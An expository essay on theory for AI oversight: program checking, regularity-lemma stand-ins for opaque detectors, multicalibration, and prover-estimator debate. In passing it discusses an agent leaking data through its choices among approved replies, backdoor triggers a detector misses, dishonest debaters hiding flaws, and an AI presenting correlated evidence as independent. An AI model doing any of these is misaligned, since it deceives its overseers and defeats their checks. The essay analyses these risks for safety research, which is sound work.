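Privacy guarantees can hold even when f's output is wrong. For some problems, a small program can also catch an opaque program's mistakes. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this approach, called program checking, in the late 1980s. A checker takes a program P and one input x. If P is correct on all inputs, the checker almost always accepts. If P(x) is wrong, it almost always reports an error. The checker treats P as a black box, so it works for any P.

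A research summary on Grantome gives the example of deciding whether two networks of points and lines, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If P claims that they match and supplies the matching, the checker can verify it line by line. If P claims that they differ, there is no matching to check. Instead, the checker secretly picks G or H by coin flip, scrambles its labels, and asks P whether the result matches G. If G and H differ, a correct P answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, P can't tell from the scrambled network which one the checker picked, so its answer agrees with the coin flip only half the time. A false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

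Some problems have no known checker. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) extends checking to the hardest problems in NP, but it has to broaden the definition of a checker to do so, and the result holds only if a special kind of proof system exists.

Self-correction goes further and recovers right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Take a linear function over bits, such as f(x) = the first bit of x plus the third, where 1 + 1 = 0. Bit strings add position by position in the same way, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any strings x and r. To compute f(x), choose r at random and return

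P(x + r) − P(r)

With x = 1010 and r = 0110, x + r is 1100. A correct P returns 1 for both 1100 and 0110, and the difference, 1 − 1 = 0, is the right value of f(1010).

On its own, each of r and x + r is a uniformly random string. If P errs on a fraction δ of inputs (not the δ of differential privacy), each call is wrong with probability δ, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ. This bound holds for every x, even one on which P always fails. With δ = 1%, the majority answer from 11 independent choices of r is wrong less than three times in 100 million. The guarantee holds whether the errors are accidental or planted, and researchers have used this to remove some kinds of backdoor.

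*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the general version, which Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed. It requires f to be random self-reducible, meaning that an easy calculation can recover f(x) from the values of f at several inputs, each random on its own. Multiplication of whole numbers and multiplication of matrices both have this property.

We also need to know that P's error rate is low, and a self-tester can estimate it without a trusted copy of f. For remainders after division by R, the tester checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂) on random pairs. A program that always returns 0 would pass, so the tester also checks that P(z + 1) equals P(z) + 1. Warmbrand requires the tester to run faster than any correct program for f. Otherwise the tester could compute f itself, and its programmer might repeat the mistakes in P.

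### How much of this carries over to safety

Sample-and-aggregate can enforce privacy because the top level controls everything privacy depends on: which records each run of the opaque function f can access, how far each run can move the result, and how much noise is added. None of these controls requires understanding what f's output means. The same approach may not work for preventing harmful text, because whether text is harmful depends on its meaning, which the top level may be unable to assess.

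The refusal rule alone guarantees nothing about harm. Adding steps to the top level doesn't help if some choice of D and A still lets a harmful answer through. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires a top level that either detects harmful answers itself or can only give answers already known to be harmless.

Program checking needs a definition of a correct answer that a small program can apply, and nobody has one for "this text is harmless". Using a second detector to read the draft answer instead would add another opaque component. Neel and colleagues' conversion doesn't help either, because D is non-certifiable. When D misses a dangerous prompt, it returns 0, just as it does for a harmless one. D could perhaps support a verdict of "harmful" by pointing to the offending passage, but there is no obvious short piece of evidence that a prompt is harmless.

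Self-correction would require a way to work out whether a prompt is dangerous from D's verdicts on random, unrelated prompts. Running D on ten paraphrases of a nerve-agent request doesn't achieve this, because all ten are still nerve-agent requests, and if D misses one it may well miss the others. Random strings would avoid that problem, but they are mostly gibberish, and D's verdicts on gibberish don't show whether the original prompt is dangerous.

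The approach does work for properties that the top level can control without judging content. The simplest case is restricting actions. Suppose A handles customer complaints by choosing a number from 1 to 64, and the top level sends the corresponding reply from a list that people have written and approved. Whatever A does, customers can only receive replies from that list. The top level could also cap refunds at €50 each and 20 a day, which limits the loss to €1,000 a day even if every refund is fraudulent. The limits on individual refunds add up to a limit on the total, as the ε's do in basic composition. The people approving the replies still have to consider which questions each reply might answer. "Yes, that is fine" is harmless when a customer asks about returning shoes, but could kill someone who asks about mixing medicines. Each choice among 64 replies can also carry six bits of information,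 so A could use a thousand replies to secretly send 750 bytes to an accomplice who knows the code.

A designer can also limit the information that reaches a component. If A receives only the hospital's noisy average, published at ε = 1, the post-processing theorem covers anything A writes from it, even if A is malicious. This works only if A has no other source for the records. A model that saw them in training may already have memorised them, and withholding files at run time does not remove chemistry that A learned from public textbooks. The component must also be isolated. Mohan and colleagues had to build isolated chambers to stop programs from passing information to each other, whereas ordinary training does not isolate the parts of a network. An engineer can more easily enforce such a limit on a whole model, by controlling its inputs and network access, than on a detector that researchers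 have found inside it.

Some outputs can be checked, unlike ordinary text. If A's job is to find a setting of switches that satisfies a list of conditions, or to write a formal mathematical proof, the top level can check each answer and discard the ones that fail. A malicious A can then withhold answers but can't get a wrong one accepted. This fits Neel and colleagues' division of labour, since users can measure how often they get an answer, and the guarantee of correctness doesn't depend on A. But the checker enforces only the conditions someone wrote down. A program proved to sort its input correctly may also copy that input to a stranger. And if a million schedules satisfy a hospital's staffing rules, A can choose one that leaves a particular ward empty on a particular night.

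## Replacing an opaque function with a simple stand-in

A small top level can't determine whether a text is harmful, so it can't guarantee harmless answers for every possible D and A. Stand-ins give a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over inputs and for a stated family of tests, but a stand-in exists for any opaque function, however complicated.

### The regularity lemma and its proof

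Let g be the opaque function, with values between 0 and 1. For the detector, g(x) = D(x). Fix a distribution over inputs, an error ε and a family F of tests. A test f gives each input a number between −1 and 1. For example, it might give 1 to every prompt that contains a chemical name and 0 to all others. A function h is a stand-in for g if every test f in F satisfies

|E[f(x) × (g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε

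where E is the average over inputs drawn from the distribution. With the chemical-name test, the condition means that the share of traffic that both contains a chemical name and gets flagged by D must be within ε of what h predicts.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that every g has a stand-in that a small circuit can compute with O(1/ε²) oracle gates, each of which calls a test from F. (O(1/ε²) means at most some fixed multiple of 1/ε².) The number of calls doesn't depend on how hard g is to compute. A simple version of the construction works like this:

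1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every x.
2. Look for a test f in F for which E[f(g − h)] is above ε or below −ε. If there is none, stop.
3. If the average is above ε, add εf(x) to h(x). If it is below −ε, subtract εf(x).
4. Clip h(x) to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.

The proof tracks the mean squared error, E[(g − h)²]. Suppose a test finds an average above ε. Adding εf to h lowers the mean squared error by

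2ε × E[f(g − h)] − ε² × E[f²]

The first term is more than 2ε², because the average is above ε. The second is at most ε², because f stays between −1 and 1. So each correction lowers the error by more than ε², and the same calculation works for subtraction. Clipping never increases the error, because g lies between 0 and 1, and moving a value from outside that range to its nearest edge brings it closer to g.

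At the start, h is never off by more than 1/2, so the mean squared error is at most 1/4. It can't fall below zero. The procedure therefore stops after fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 for ε = 0.1. (Trevisan and colleagues clip a running total of all the corrections instead. Their proof needs an extra term but gives a bound of the same order.)

Suppose D flags exactly the prompts that contain a chemical name, which make up 30% of traffic, and F has only two tests, the chemical-name test and the constant 1. With ε = 0.1, one run of the procedure stops after eight corrections. The stand-in then gives 0.7 on prompts with a chemical name, where D gives 1, and 0.2 on the rest, where D gives 0.

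How close h comes to g depends on how well the tests in F can predict g. For a yes-or-no function, Trevisan and colleagues show that the stand-in's average error is at most about twice that of the best predictor in F, plus a small multiple of ε. If some test matches D on 97% of prompts, h is off by at most about 0.06 on average. If no test comes close to D, h may be badly wrong on most prompts, but no test in F can separate the prompts where h is too high from those where it is too low.

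Some functions need on the order of 1/ε² calls. Suppose F consists of 15 functions, each of which gives every input +1 or −1 by a coin flip, made once and then fixed. Let g(x) be 1 if most of them give x a +1, and 0 otherwise. For each function f in F, E[f × g] is about 0.105. A stand-in that never calls one of the functions has almost no correlation with it, so the stand-in's error on that function is above 0.1. To keep every error within 0.1, the stand-in must therefore call all 15. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (2018) proves more generally that a stand-in that uses the tests as black boxes needs at least some fixed multiple of 1/ε² calls in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

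### Predictions for overlapping groups

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum reached the same condition in 2018 while working on fair predictions for overlapping groups. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction for each group in a chosen collection matches that group's average outcome. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this is the condition in the regularity lemma if we write each group as a test that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The condition weights each error by the size of the group, so it does not protect a group that makes up less than ε of the population.

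Suppose a hospital predicts five-year survival for 400 patients, and the groups are smokers and people over 65.

| 100 patients of each kind | Survivors | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smokers nor over 65 | 95 | 85% | 95% |
| Smokers aged 65 or under | 55 | 65% | 55% |
| Non-smokers over 65 | 55 | 65% | 55% |
| Smokers over 65 | 55 | 45% | 55% |

Predictor 1 is multiaccurate. It predicts 65 + 45 = 110 survivors among the 200 smokers, and 110 survive. The numbers are the same for people over 65. For all 400 patients, it predicts 260 survivors, and 260 survive. But of the 100 smokers whose predicted chance of survival is 45%, 55 survive.

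Multicalibration rules this out. It requires that, among people in the same group who receive the same prediction v, the share with a positive outcome be close to v. Predictor 2 meets this condition, but Predictor 1 doesn't. Casacuberta and colleagues give a version of the theorem that still needs only O(1/ε²) calls to the tests, but its guarantee doesn't cover predictions that too few people share.

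Even multicalibration covers only the groups on the list. Suppose instead that 75 patients survive in each of the top and bottom rows and 35 in each of the middle rows. A predictor that gives everyone 55% is multicalibrated for smokers and for people over 65, because 110 of the 200 patients in each group survive. But it is wrong by 20 percentage points for every patient. Adding "smokers over 65" to the list would expose the error.

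The word "regularity" comes from graph theory. In 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved that the points of any large network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan later found a weaker version with far fewer parts. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) matches multiaccuracy to the Frieze-Kannan version and a strict form of multicalibration to Szemerédi's. Ordinary multicalibration lies between the two and led to a new kind of graph regularity.

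### What the observer may use

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. Either these are the real outcomes, or someone has generated them by flipping a coin weighted by the program's prediction for that patient. The program passes if the board can't tell which kind it has received by more than a margin of ε. How hard it is to pass depends on the board's access to the program:

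- With no access, the board has only the files and the outcomes. Passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
- With sample access, it also has the program's prediction for each patient in the sample, so it can compare patients who received the same prediction. Passing is equivalent to multicalibration.
- With oracle access, it can run the program on any patient, including an invented one who resembles somebody in the sample.
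- With code access, it can also read the program.

If circuits of size s can carry out the board's tests, a program of size O(s/ε²) can pass under either no access or sample access. Oracle access is much more demanding because the tests contain calls to the program, so every correction to the program also makes the tests larger. If a test makes ten calls to the current program, adding that test can make the next version about 11 times as large. Twenty-four corrections like this would multiply the size by about 10²⁵. Dwork and colleagues also proved that, under plausible assumptions, a program that passes with oracle or code access can't always stay polynomial in the size of the tests and in 1/ε.

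They see this as support for a political demand that auditors be able to run courts' risk-scoring algorithms on cases of their choice, because auditing past predictions is a weaker check.

The extra access at each level is to the program that makes the predictions, which is the stand-in. The board learns about the original, which is real patients' survival, only from one outcome for each randomly drawn patient. People who test an AI model can do more, because they can run D on any prompt they choose, including the same prompt twice. If D's verdicts are coin flips made once and then fixed, the two verdicts will always agree, but two coin flips generated from the stand-in h = 1/2 will disagree half the time.

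### Separating the predictable from the random

A stand-in can also help locate the inputs on which simple programs can't predict g. Suppose every simple program disagrees with D on at least 1% of prompts. Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma (1995) shows that, even if each program errs on different prompts, there is one fixed set of prompts on which all simple programs do barely better than guessing. Holenstein later proved that this set can contain 2% of all prompts. That is the largest possible share, since guessing wrong half the time on 2% of prompts produces errors on 1%. Trevisan and colleagues derived the lemma from their stand-in by weighting each input in proportion to |g(x) − h(x)|, though this guaranteed a set only half as large.

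Casacuberta and colleagues used multicalibration to prove a stronger version that doesn't require D to be hard to predict. A small circuit sorts the prompts into O(1/ε) pieces. Within each piece that isn't too small, the tests can't distinguish D's verdicts from flips of a coin with fixed bias. If D flags 10% of the prompts in a piece, some set containing 20% of that piece is about half flagged, and simple programs can do little better than guess D's verdicts on it. If D flags nothing in a piece, no such set is needed. The size of the sorting circuit grows only polynomially with 1/ε, whereas in a similar theorem from 2008 it grew exponentially.

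This is a precise version of knowing what a component does without knowing how it works. Up to the error ε, the pieces and their biases contain everything the tests can detect about D's verdicts. But if D flags 10% of the prompts in a piece, a researcher can't tell from this information which prompts those are.

Casacuberta and colleagues also strengthened the dense model theorem, which grew out of work by Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler on patterns in the prime numbers. The theorem concerns a set R that may contain very few of the possible inputs but that the tests can't distinguish from a random sample of them. If a subset of R contains a tenth of R, the tests can't distinguish that subset from some set containing about a tenth of all possible inputs. Mathematicians can then apply theorems about large sets to very small ones.

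All of this works best when the function has a short output. D returns one bit, but A writes text. For a function with ℓ output bits, the complexity of the stand-ins in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* grows as 2^ℓ/ε², and black-box stand-ins can't do much better. If A picks one of 64 approved replies, ℓ is 6 and the extra factor is only 64. If A writes a free-text answer of about a dozen characters, ℓ is around 100 and the factor is about 10³⁰. Multicalibration is even harder to achieve for long outputs. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* proves that its complexity must grow exponentially with the number of possible outputs, which is 64 even for the approved replies. The paper also shows that multiaccuracy with a more limited kind of calibration is enough for several of the main applications, and that its complexity is only polynomial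 in the number of outputs.

### Stand-ins that pass tests larger than themselves

The stand-ins described so far are larger than the tests they pass, and Trevisan and colleagues showed that in general they have to be. For a given size s, they choose g at random from a family of functions that no circuit of size s can predict noticeably better than chance, although a somewhat larger circuit can compute them exactly. Any h of size s then has almost no correlation with g. If the tests may be slightly larger than s, g itself is one of the tests, and it detects the difference between g and h.

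*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026), which supersedes the *Supersimulators* preprint, avoids this obstacle by letting s depend on g. The counterexample fixes s first and then picks a g that defeats every stand-in of that size. Dwork and Tankala start with a small stand-in of size s and allow tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰. If one of these tests detects an error above ε, they use it to correct the stand-in, which now has a size of about s¹⁰⁰. They then allow tests up to the hundredth power of the new size, and so on.

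As in the original proof, each correction lowers the mean squared error by a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited. At one of these sizes, no permitted test detects an error, and they call the result a supersimulator. They note that the idea was already implicit in Dwork and colleagues' construction for code access, where the tests have to be larger than the program because they read its code.

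The limit on the supersimulator's size is enormous. For inputs of n bits and ε = 0.1, raising the size to the hundredth power 24 times would turn n into n to the power 10⁴⁸. Dwork and Tankala give n to the power 10³⁰⁰ as a safe upper limit. A complete table of g has 2ⁿ rows, which is smaller than that limit unless n is above roughly 10³⁰³, so the limit is no improvement on writing out the whole table for any input that could physically exist. A particular g could have a far smaller supersimulator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

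The result is more useful for proving other theorems, including one about the limits of random testing. Suppose a small program receives a few randomly chosen inputs and g's value on each, and must decide whether g has a certain property. It must usually accept if g has the property, and usually reject if g differs on more than a small fraction of inputs from every function that has it. Dwork and Tankala proved that any property such a program can test is roughly a fact about g's average values over a limited number of input categories, and that a small circuit can sort inputs into those categories.

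"D flags at least 90% of prompts that contain a chemical name" is a property of this kind, but "D has no trigger" is not. Changing D's verdict on a single prompt can make the second claim false while barely changing any average.

They also calculate that if such a program examines m inputs, and the stand-in has error δ against tests derived from the program, replacing g with the stand-in changes the chance of acceptance by at most 2mδ. With 100 prompts and δ = 0.0001, the change is at most two percentage points.

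### Why stand-ins miss rare failures

A simple stand-in h for D can support some safety claims about averages. Let H(x) be 1 if A's answer to x would be harmful and 0 otherwise. Under the refusal rule, the model gives harmful answers at a rate of E[H × (1 − D)]. Replacing D with h changes this rate by E[H × (D − h)], which is at most ε in absolute value if H is one of the tests in F. The argument requires a reliable way to recognise harmful answers, but A can remain opaque because computing H only requires running A and checking its answer.

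However, a stand-in can be completely wrong about anything rarer than ε. If D flags fewer than 10% of prompts, the constant h(x) = 0, a "detector" that never flags anything, is a valid stand-in for it at ε = 0.1. This holds even for tests with unlimited computing power. A smaller ε gives more protection, but the number of corrections that may be needed grows quickly:

| ε | Upper limit on corrections | Share of inputs on which h can be completely wrong |
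|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 2.5 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²³ | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

If nerve-agent requests again make up one prompt in 100,000, the stand-in can be wrong on all of them unless ε is below 0.00001. At that precision, it may be a sum of billions of terms, too many for anyone to read.

Suppose D is perfect except that it misses some dangerous prompts, which make up one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. A perfect detector differs from D only on those inputs, so no test can separate the two by more than 2⁻⁴⁰, and the perfect detector is a valid stand-in for D. A researcher who studied the stand-in would find no faults, but would be wrong to conclude that D has none. A service that receives 100 million random prompts a day would run into the failure about once in 30 years, but an attacker who knows one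 of the missed prompts could trigger it on the first attempt.

Cryptographers often need a very small ε. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) considers ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ for a function with a 256-bit input and a one-bit output. Earlier bounds grew as 1/ε⁴ and gave a stand-in larger than 2²⁵⁶, which is no smaller than the hardest function on 256-bit inputs would need. The paper's own bound grows as 1/ε², so the stand-in is on the order of 2¹²⁰ times as large as the tests. This improvement is meaningful for a security proof, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to understand a detector by reading its stand-in.

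Researchers can learn more by changing the distribution of prompts. Suppose they build a stand-in for a mixture in which half the prompts are nerve-agent requests, and include a test that picks out those requests. With ε = 0.01, the stand-in's average verdict on the requests must be within two percentage points of D's, and the procedure needs fewer than 2,500 corrections. If D misses 30% of the requests, the stand-in will miss between 28% and 32%. But, as with hand-written tests, the guarantee covers only requests like the ones they included, and researchers can't give extra weight to a trigger they don't know about.

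### Finding one, and being able to read it

The regularity lemma guarantees that a stand-in exists, but the search in step 2 of the construction may be very hard. If F is a list of 1,000 tests, researchers can run D on a large sample of prompts and estimate the average for each test in turn. If F contains every circuit up to a certain size, there are far too many to try. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning a stand-in from samples may be computationally hard even if g is one of the functions in F. For example, D could be a small circuit containing a secret key that makes its verdicts look random to anyone without the key.

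Training a neural network is one way to search. *Supersimulators* mentions a 2024 result that the network with the lowest squared error among all networks of a given size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. But ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find that network, and whatever it finds would be another neural network that nobody understands.

Researchers who have D's weights want a stand-in they can understand, since D itself is already a perfect match. The lemma limits how many times the stand-in calls the tests, but doesn't require the tests to be understandable. If F contains only simple tests, such as whether a prompt mentions a chemical, people may be able to read a stand-in with 20 terms, but it is guaranteed to match D only on what simple tests can measure. Adding large neural networks to F makes the guarantee much stronger, but turns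 the stand-in into a small top-level circuit whose parts are opaque. This is less of a problem when nobody has to read the stand-in, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof about debate, which requires only that a circuit of limited size exists.

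## A use in AI oversight: debate with subclaims nobody can check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use their stand-in to protect a human judge from arguments containing claims that neither the judge nor any AI can check. UK AISI cites this work as its example of how small circuits over opaque functions are already useful for alignment.

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, but people can't reliably judge a 50,000-line program. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AIs debate the answer in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI, Alice, writes a large change to a program, and the other, Bob, claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can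 look that up without reading the program. In this kind of debate, called recursive debate, the AIs keep splitting a claim into subclaims until they reach one that a person can settle.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x.

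Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob contests an interval without a factor, Alice's subclaim is true and he loses. If he guesses correctly, she divides that interval into ten more. When one of q subclaims is false in each round, Bob's chance of finding the flaw by guessing at random for d rounds is 1/q^d, or 1 in 1,000 for ten subclaims and three rounds. The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

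Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after running into it in experiments with human debaters. A later protocol avoids it by making the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge, but this loses the main advantage of recursive debate.

### The protocol, round by round

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and never has to find the flaw. The designers fix the number of splits, d, and a number ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to errors in the subclaims.

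1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random generator produces a "yes" with that probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple agreed rule determines whether the claim is true from whether the subclaims are.
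3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and can make them depend on one another.
4. The generator draws a true-or-false answer for every subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns these into a verdict of 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low", she receives (verdict − p) times the stake. If she said "too high", she receives (p − verdict) times the stake.
5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged. It becomes the current claim, the stake grows by a factor of ρ, and the debaters return to step 2.
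6. After d splits, a person judges the remaining claim. That judgement takes the place of the verdict, and the stake is now 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the initial reward is 1/64 and the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Before the last round, Bob's probabilities are compared only with his earlier ones, so nobody needs to know which subclaims are true. Alice must also supply the evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor the evidence to it.

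Bob now has a good reply to the false claim that x is prime. Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false. Bob gives a 0% probability that x is prime and says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. Every draw contains one false subclaim, so the verdict is always 0, as Bob predicted, and Alice gains nothing. If he had instead given ten independent probabilities of 90%, all ten subclaims would be true in 35% of draws, and Alice could gain by saying that his 0% was too low.

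Alice next picks a subclaim. Suppose a person can judge it directly and Alice says 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". If she splits the subclaim into ten again, with at most one flaw hidden among them, Bob can give each new subclaim a 99% chance, so he is off by only 0.01 on the true ones.

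If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9. But Bob can consult Alice's procedures, so he would have known too and given that subclaim a low probability.

### How sensitive an argument may be

An honest Alice faces the opposite danger, that Bob will spread small doubts over many true subclaims and use them to reject a true conclusion. Stability limits this danger. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each of Bob's probabilities is within ε of the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one), the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε, however Bob's errors depend on one another.

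Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works if a majority of studies support it. Suppose that 8 of 12 studies do. To overturn the majority, Bob must cast doubt on two of the eight at once. He can claim a 40% chance that two of them, chosen at random, are wrong. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 40% × 2/8 = 10%, but the verdict is wrong with probability 40%, which is four times as high. No other pattern of doubt gives a higher ratio, so ρ = 4.

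If only 7 of the 12 studies support the drug, ρ rises to 7 because a single error overturns the majority, and if all 12 do, ρ falls to 2. An argument in which all q steps must be correct has ρ = q. Bob can reject the whole argument by assigning a doubt of 1/q to each step, just as he does when Alice has hidden a flaw.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem gives a lower bound on an honest prover's expected payoff. If Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in her argument, and every split is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. If each of the two conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the bound still holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

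This works because the stakes grow. Take ρ = 4 and d = 2 again, and suppose the true answer is yes but Bob gives it a 0% chance, which saves him the initial 1/64. Alice says "too low". If Bob is honest about the subclaims, the verdict is 1 and she receives 1/16. To keep the verdict at 0, he must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. If he is honest after the second split, he pays 1/4 of a stake of 1/4, or 1/16 again. If he stays consistent with his lie, he must be wrong by at least 1/16 about one of the new subclaims, and the human judge catches him at a stake of 1. In every case Bob pays at least 1/16, which is more than the 1/64 he saved.

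The soundness theorem limits a dishonest prover. For any strategy that Alice adopts and any margin η above zero, some Bob can keep her average payoff below

(the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

even if her arguments are unstable or contain subclaims that nobody can check. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits, and he may query Alice at each gate.

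The proof constructs Bob by the correction method behind the regularity lemma. The tests are small circuits that query Alice, and Bob starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers equal probability. After at most O(2^q/δ²) corrections, no test can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers by a margin of δ. Each correction changes 2^q probabilities, and producing the full list adds another factor of 2^q, so the three factors multiply to 2^(3q). The tests account for the factor of q × n. Alice can gain only about 2δ per round, so setting δ = η/(2d + 1) keeps her total gain within η and accounts for the factor of d²/η².

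Together the theorems imply that Alice does best by being honest if she must commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose she can answer everything in her arguments on all but 1% of questions, and the arguments are stable on all but 1%. If both debaters play close enough to their best, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, "close enough" means within about 0.00016 of the best possible payoff. For 12 subclaims and a 1,000-bit question, Bob would need on the order of 10²³ gates if the constant in the big-O bound were 1. A thirteenth subclaim would multiply that by more than eight, so q has to stay fixed as questions get longer.

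### What the 2026 version corrected

This definition and these theorems date from July 2026 and correct an error in the 2025 preprint, which many pages still describe. The old theorem required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the verdict, so that if Bob was off by less than ε on each subclaim, the verdict could change by less than ε/2. But it measured his error on each subclaim given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones, which excluded cases where Bob bunches his errors together.

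Doubts can overturn a verdict far more often when they are bunched than when they are independent. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies support the drug and Bob gives each of the 80 a 10% chance of being wrong. If the doubts are independent, they overturn the majority about once in 11,000 draws. If he says instead that there is a 40% chance that 20 of the 80 are wrong together, each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the verdict is wrong 40% of the time.

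The new definition covers both cases. It also makes ρ at least 1 for any rule that depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always assert, with probability ε, a whole set of errors that reverses the verdict. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff changed from (1 − ε)/n to 1/ρ^(d+1), and the factor in the size of Bob's circuit grew from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q).

### Objections and limits

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum post about the original version of the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting correct arguments that look the same, and prover-estimator debate still rejects those if they are delicate. Irving agreed. How much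 this matters depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and save debate for evidence that doesn't depend on a single step.

Finding a suitable Bob is also difficult. The correction method uses the true answers, which nobody has, so it proves that such a Bob exists without providing a practical way to build him. UK AISI suspects that building him always takes exponential time and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. Bob is also designed for one fixed Alice. If training changes her strategy, he may need a new strategy too, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

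He must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. Irving says this won't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model. The protocol also doesn't correct the judge's errors, so if people consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims. The rule for combining subclaims has to be right as well. For example, twelve studies are much weaker evidence if they all used the same faulty data, and UK AISI warns that an AI could present correlated evidence as independent.

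The soundness guarantee is an average over questions. If Alice lies on one question in a million, the theorem lowers the limit on her payoff by only a millionth of 1/ρ^(d+1), and any realistic η would be much larger than that. This weakness matters most if she can choose which question to lie about.

The theorem protects a judge from subclaims that nobody understands, but it doesn't show that the network making them is safe, because even a perfect debate would evaluate only Alice's answers and not how she produces them. She could contain a backdoor, debate honestly on every question without the trigger, and receive the full reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore use debate to provide a good training reward and rely on continued training to make the model itself behave well. They consider this sufficient only in low-stakes settings.

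### A stricter protocol without estimates

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by four of the six authors, describes a protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice must state which subclaims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her list, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

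Suppose Alice claims that 8 of 12 studies support the drug when no more than 6 do. At least two of her eight supporting claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. If his chance is at least 1/ρ in each of d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64, so he needs 293 debates to catch her with 99% probability. Checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take 12³ = 1,728 human judgements.

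This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to estimate probabilities or contain a copy of Alice, so the stand-in is unnecessary for these problems. The protection comes from a known rule whose sensitivity Bob can calculate without understanding the subclaims.

Delicate arguments still fail. An honest Alice with 7 studies out of 12 would lose immediately at ρ = 4. Li and colleagues also prove that this limitation is unavoidable if a checker can only query human judgement as a black box. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ and each claim at the bottom is a different question for the judge, m queries can't reliably settle the question unless m is at least about ρ^d. For any such checker, they find a set of human answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, but the checker has at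 most an m/ρ^d chance of querying any of them.

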